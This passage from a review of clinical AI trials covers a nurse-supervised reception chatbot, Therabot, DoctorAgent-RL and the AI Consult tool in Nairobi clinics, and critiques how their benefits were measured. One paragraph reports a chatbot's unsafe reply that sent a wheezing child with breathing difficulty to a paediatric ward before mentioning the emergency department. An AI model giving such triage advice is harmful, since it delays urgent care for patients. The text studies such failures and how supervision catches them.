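The nurses' part in the trial makes it harder to say what the chatbot achieved. *From general to specific*, a commentary on the system, reports that the system raised an alert if a reply contained phrases typical of uncertainty, if GPT-4 flagged it as risky, or if the local information didn't support it. A nurse then reviewed the reply. According to *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a 2026 review, the alerts missed six of 40 uncertain or potentially harmful replies. The review also notes that 20 nurses rotated between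 the two groups every four hours, and that the analysis apparently did not account for this. If some nurses or shifts were better than others, the results are less certain than the published statistics suggest.

One of the chatbot's unsafe replies shows why the nurses mattered. A parent reported that a wheezing child was suddenly having difficulty breathing. The nurse said to go straight to the emergency department. The chatbot first suggested the paediatric department on the third floor and mentioned the emergency department only at the end.

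### Therabot

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot on adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Therabot was trained on data based on established practice in psychotherapy and cognitive behavioural therapy. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression and 31% for anxiety, and that concerns related to eating disorders fell by an average of 19%.

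Some of the improvement these percentages measure among Therabot's users would have happened anyway. People often join a trial when they feel particularly bad, and many then get better without treatment. Researchers can estimate this effect from the waiting-list group and subtract it. If symptoms of depression had fallen by 20% in that group, for example, Therabot would account for about 31 of the 51 percentage points.

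Comparing Therabot with a waiting list can't separate the effect of its training from the effect of having any responsive chatbot to write to. The users knew they were getting help, and the system prompted them to write. The researchers recruited them through online advertisements, so they were probably more willing than most to confide in software. Brodeur and colleagues describe how staff also monitored Therabot's replies and contacted users when a reply was inappropriate or someone seemed to be in danger. The people on the waiting list had no chatbot, so they didn't get this attention either.

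The Mental Elf, a mental health research blog, summarises three reasons Therabot's researchers suggest for its success: it draws on proven therapies, users could reach it at any time, and it could hold an open-ended conversation. Only the first depends on the special training, since an ordinary chatbot also offers the other two. An ordinary chatbot may also have learned a good deal about cognitive behavioural therapy.

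Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that people rated their trust in Therabot as comparable to that in a mental health professional. AMIE's patients were warier, though they had one chat before an appointment, while Therabot's users could return whenever they liked. The Therabot trial is good evidence that a supervised therapy chatbot can help. To test whether the expert-written dialogues matter, researchers would need a third group using the same model with only a careful prompt.

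### DoctorAgent-RL's test with patients

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe DoctorAgent-RL in *Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 consultations with added reasoning, then used RL with simulated patients. With real patients, the model's diagnosis was an exact match 70% of the time. They present this as a definitive answer to whether a model trained in simulation stays accurate with unpredictable real people.

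A match rate of 70% doesn't show whether the training helped, because the rate depends heavily on who the patients are. The same model got only 35.6% of diagnoses right with the Note2Chat team's simulated hospital patients, and it could easily score much higher in a clinic where most patients have common infections. Attributing the result to the training would require testing the untrained Qwen2.5-7B with the same real patients.

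The model's exact-match rate of 70% with real people is also hard to compare with its earlier score of 53.9% on simulated consultations. The earlier score is an average of the marks from 0 to 5 that a judge model gave for diagnosis and advice, so the higher figure doesn't show that the model did better with real people.

The simulated tests are more informative about training. Leaving out RL lowered the average score by 6.5%, and leaving out SFT by 5.5%. On 100 simulated consultations, people who didn't know which model was which rated DoctorAgent-RL's diagnoses and questions above those of the other models, including the untrained Qwen. But as Liévin and colleagues point out, DoctorAgent-RL was trained on consultations of at most 10 turns, while spoken consultations average about 150. A patient who gives a long, disorderly account would be quite unlike those in its training.

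### A general model in Kenyan clinics

AI Consult shows how much results can depend on the clinic when the model has no clinical training. It runs at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi where most patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then do an internship. Using prompts based on Kenyan guidelines, GPT-4o checks the record as the officer fills it in. A green mark means no concern, a yellow one suggests a second look, and a red warning stays on the screen until the officer acknowledges it.

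*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinical officers with and without an AI decision support tool. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records blind found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers who had the tool. The reductions were larger when GPT-4.1 reviewed visits, at 19% for diagnostic errors and 22% for treatment errors, so relying on its reviews alone would have overstated the benefit.

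The tool had little effect in the first month, when officers who could see the red warnings left almost as many problems uncorrected as officers whose warnings were hidden. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the officers, and told each officer how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their peers. The officers acted on the warnings more often after that, and the reduction in errors grew. Penda had also made the tool faster and adjusted its thresholds during the first month, so coaching may not explain all of the improvement.

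Fewer errors did not clearly lead to healthier patients. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that focused on patients' outcomes. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of the AI group and 2.0% of the control group. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction because the groups were unevenly spread across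 the clinics, one of which had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group.

Officers with AI Consult again kept better records, with about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for both diagnosis and treatment plan. Outcomes did not visibly improve, possibly because about 98% of patients avoided treatment failure without the tool. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate. A 13% fall, like the fall in treatment errors in the earlier study, would have taken the rate from 2.0% to 1.74%. Detecting that difference would require about 43,000 patients per group by the formula used earlier for AgentClinic, or 64,000 with the trial's own allowance for patients who share an officer. The trial had about 4,700 per group.

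Officers also ignored much of the advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases and partly in 57%. The panel thought 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. GPT-4o is now well behind the best models, and Agweyu and colleagues expect newer ones to do better. But if officers treat a better model's warnings the same way, patients won't benefit from much of the improvement.

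### How a clinic can hide or create a benefit

Supervision can hide most of the effect of training. Suppose 10% of an untrained chatbot's replies are unsafe and training halves that to 5%. If patients receive every reply, a study needs about 430 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, counting one reply per patient. Now suppose a nurse corrects 85% of the unsafe replies, the share that the reception chatbot's alerts caught. Unsafe replies then reach 1.5% of patients using the untrained chatbot and 0.75% of those using the trained one, and the study needs about 3,100 patients per group.

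*Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* found four patient-facing systems that researchers had tested in live or prospective studies. Nurses or physicians kept the final say over clinical decisions in all four. This oversight can make a model's own effect harder to see, but few researchers would remove it for that reason. Two physicians were available to catch mistakes for AMIE's patients, whereas the 1,298 people in the *Nature Medicine* study had to decide for themselves what to do with a chatbot's advice.

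The choice of patients can also skew a study's results. AMIE's study had already sent emergencies elsewhere, so it couldn't have shown an advantage for a model trained to recognise them. A study of volunteers can overestimate a chatbot's benefit, because they may benefit more than the patients who would receive it in ordinary care.

Workflow can create a benefit that doesn't depend on the model's skill. A specialist who usually knows only a patient's age and sex will save time with any reasonable history, so PreA might have shortened consultations even with a much weaker model. A well-trained model and a mediocre one could then look equally good in the same workflow.

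Penda's clinics used a technique that could help separate these effects. For officers in the control group, AI Consult ran silently and recorded the warnings it would have given. A developer could run a base model and its trained version silently on the same visits, and physicians could compare each model's advice with what later happened to the patients. This would work for a tool that reads a clinician's notes, but less well for a model that questions patients, because a model running silently can't ask them anything.
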